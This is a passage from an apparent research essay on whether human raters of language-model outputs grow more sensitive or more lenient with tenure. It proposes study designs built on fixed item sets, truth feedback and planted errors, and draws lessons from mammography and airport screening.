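Here $s$ is the spread of the evidence among harmless bags divided by its spread among dangerous ones. The estimate of 0.5 comes from a second experiment with 124 screeners. If $s$ were also 0.5 for raters of language models, the $d_a$ of the "more lenient" rater in the table would have fallen from 0.85 to 0.62. To count as equally sensitive, that rater would have to reject only about 5% of right answers instead of 11%.

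The choice of measure can affect whether a rater seems to have become less sensitive or only more lenient. Researchers can estimate $s$ by asking raters how sure they are, since each level of confidence acts as a different threshold. Wen and colleagues collected confidence on five levels, which gives four points on the curve. They warn that the ratings aren't true probabilities because their payment scheme discouraged answers of 50%, but estimating $s$ only requires the ratings to be in the right order.

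### Why tenure records are hard to interpret

A company could check how its raters' judgments changed over the months, but the raters who stay are a selected group, as they were in OpenAI's summarization project. In Hata and colleagues' experiment, 267 workers had to meet the 96% standard and could see their scores, and 200 of them stopped working once they fell below it. If half of 100 raters reject 70% of wrong answers and half reject 50%, the average is 60%. If 40 of the weaker raters then leave, the average rises to 67% even though nobody has improved.

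Other changes make veterans look worse. After an update, the model may make fewer obvious errors, so the same rater accepts a larger share of its wrong answers. A company may revise its guidelines so that raters tolerate small errors in helpful answers. If it sends its hardest tasks to the people it trusts most, experienced raters will have more chances to miss errors. All of these would look like habituation in a simple chart of false positive rates by tenure.

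Statistical correction has limits because a rater's tenure is today's date minus their start date. Comparing raters on the same day holds the model and guideline constant, but the veterans are only those who stayed. Following one rater over time avoids that problem, but the model and guideline change as their tenure grows.

Zhang and Esposito (2026) show in *Reliability of AI Agents* how large such effects can be. Reviewers at a recruitment firm scored 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored all of them until May 21, when a second joined and took on roughly half of each batch. The second reviewer's scores on the same batches were 0.79 standard deviations lower. That difference alone would have lowered the average by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the raw trend flattened. After correcting for the reviewers, they found that the agent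 had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

The correction was possible because the first reviewer stayed throughout and the two reviewers worked on the same batches. But it assumes that each reviewer's strictness stayed constant. If both had become more lenient at the same pace, the scores would have risen just as if the agent had improved. Overlap between raters therefore can't reveal habituation that they all share.

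### A study that would separate the views

To get around this, researchers need outputs that stay the same while the raters gain experience. They would build a pool of outputs carefully checked in advance as right or wrong, half from a model trained on this team's ratings and half from the same model before that training. Veterans and newcomers would judge outputs drawn at random from this pool, without knowing which version produced them. Wen and colleagues' experiment included both versions and the known answers, but no veteran raters.

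Researchers can't randomly assign experience to raters the way they can assign outputs. They could approximate this by accepting more applicants than the company needs at once and randomly choosing who starts now and who starts in six months. Both groups would take the same test when the second group arrives. The company would also have to pay raters who had left in the meantime to come back for the test, or the first group would again include only those who stayed.

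Part of the pool would serve as a fixed set, which raters judge again every month or so without ever seeing the answers. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) did something like this in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each rated six AI-generated research ideas and one written by a person. Typically about three weeks later, they rated six new AI ideas and the same human idea, which nobody had told them they would see again. Between rounds, the team tuned its system to the first ratings. The new AI ideas seemed better than the old ones until the team adjusted for the change in how people rated the human idea.

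One repeated item is not enough to judge whether an individual rater has changed. At Duke, a person's rating on the ten-point scale had to move by about 4.4 points before the change could be distinguished from ordinary inconsistency. The average rise was 0.44 points, which could have been chance. Research ideas also have no known correct rating, so the design could detect a change in standards but not a loss of sensitivity.

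The size of the set depends on how small a difference it must detect. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), where the raters were language models, 20 repeated essays were enough to detect four of five changes in strictness, and the smallest change needed about 100. The distinctions in the table above are harder to detect. A study would need roughly 250 judgments of right outputs per group for an 80% chance of telling an $F$ of 0.20 from one of 0.11. It would need about 1,100 per group to tell 0.15 from 0.11, which is the difference between overlooking a tell and being lenient. Thirty raters who each judged 40 right outputs would supply that many, but in practice a study should collect more because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

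Raters might also remember items when they see them again. Wen and colleagues never showed anyone the same question twice because people might do better the second time. A company could repeat the whole set of items every month but give each rater a different part of it each time.

The experiment would randomly divide the newcomers into three groups, all of which would read the guideline and judge the same practice items. The first group would get no feedback. After each item, the second would learn which answer the researchers had preferred, and the third would learn which answer was right. If the researchers preferred the right answer on 95 of 100 items, the feedback to the second and third groups would differ on only five. The practice set therefore needs many items like those in the screening example, where polished wrong answers fooled the people who wrote the key.

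It would help to test veteran raters on some tells they have seen hundreds of times and others that are new to them. Habituation should weaken their reaction to the familiar tells but not to the new ones. If veterans miss both kinds more often than newcomers do, they are more likely tired or bored than habituated.

### What each view predicts

| Comparison | Raters learn error tells | Raters get used to tells | Raters learn only the guideline |
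|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans and newcomers, on the model trained against raters | Veterans have a higher $d'$ | Veterans have a lower $d'$, mainly for errors with familiar tells | Same $d'$, but veterans agree more with researchers |
| Veterans and newcomers, on the model before that training | Veterans have a larger advantage, since the old tells are still there | Veterans lose less if the style is less familiar | Same $d'$ |
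| The same people on the fixed set over several months | $d'$ rises | $d'$ falls | $d'$ stays level while agreement rises |
| Newcomers with different training | $d'$ rises most with truth feedback | $d'$ falls with exposure, perhaps least with truth feedback | Agreement feedback raises agreement but not $d'$ |

If newcomers given truth feedback did better, defenders of the guideline view could still say that companies rarely give such feedback, so the other two groups are a better test. If newcomers given only the guideline or only the researchers' preferences also became more sensitive over the months, then ordinary rating work teaches raters to find errors. If those who learned the researchers' preferences became worse on the items where the researchers were wrong, that would strongly support the guideline view.

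A rater might learn to distrust invented links while getting used to invented statistics in the same six months, leaving the average $d'$ unchanged. Researchers would have to report results separately for each tell to notice these opposite changes.

### Known answers in ordinary work

Other fields already do parts of this routinely. According to *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, Australia's breast screening program sends radiologists the results of all biopsies every month. Every three months, each radiologist also gets a report with their number of readings, recall rate, and the cancers they found and missed. New radiologists must do 2,000 practice readings before they can report on their own. Few language-model raters on NVIDIA's project would have judged nearly that many responses.

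Experience seems to go with better detection in mammography. In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a small pilot, radiologists with up to ten years in their role caught 72.2% of cancers on a test set, while trainees caught 53.3%. The two groups differed in much besides practice, a problem that randomized trials can address. In *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation*, Geller, Bogart and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to one of three groups to test training in reading mammograms.

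Showing raters the correct answers can change how lenient they are as well as how well they tell cases apart. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists worked through a training set with immediate feedback and then read a second set. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, rose by 11.4%, but false positives rose by 15% and the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of overall accuracy, fell by 5.4%. Another measure, which also accounts for where on the image they marked the cancer, improved. Anyone who looked only at sensitivity would have missed the rise in false positives. The two sets contained different images, so the training may not explain all of these changes.

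The easiest method to copy would be the one airports use. Their software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and notifies the screener immediately afterwards that the threat was fake. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes how screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take further training. An AI company could mix checked answers, some right and some wrong, into its raters' normal work and calculate $H$ and $F$ for each rater every month.

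The planted errors could make raters stricter by making errors seem more common. One of the experiments on probe trials tests this by checking whether the probes still help people find rare targets when they get no feedback. A company comparing veterans with newcomers should therefore plant the same share of errors in everyone's work and keep that share constant as the model improves.
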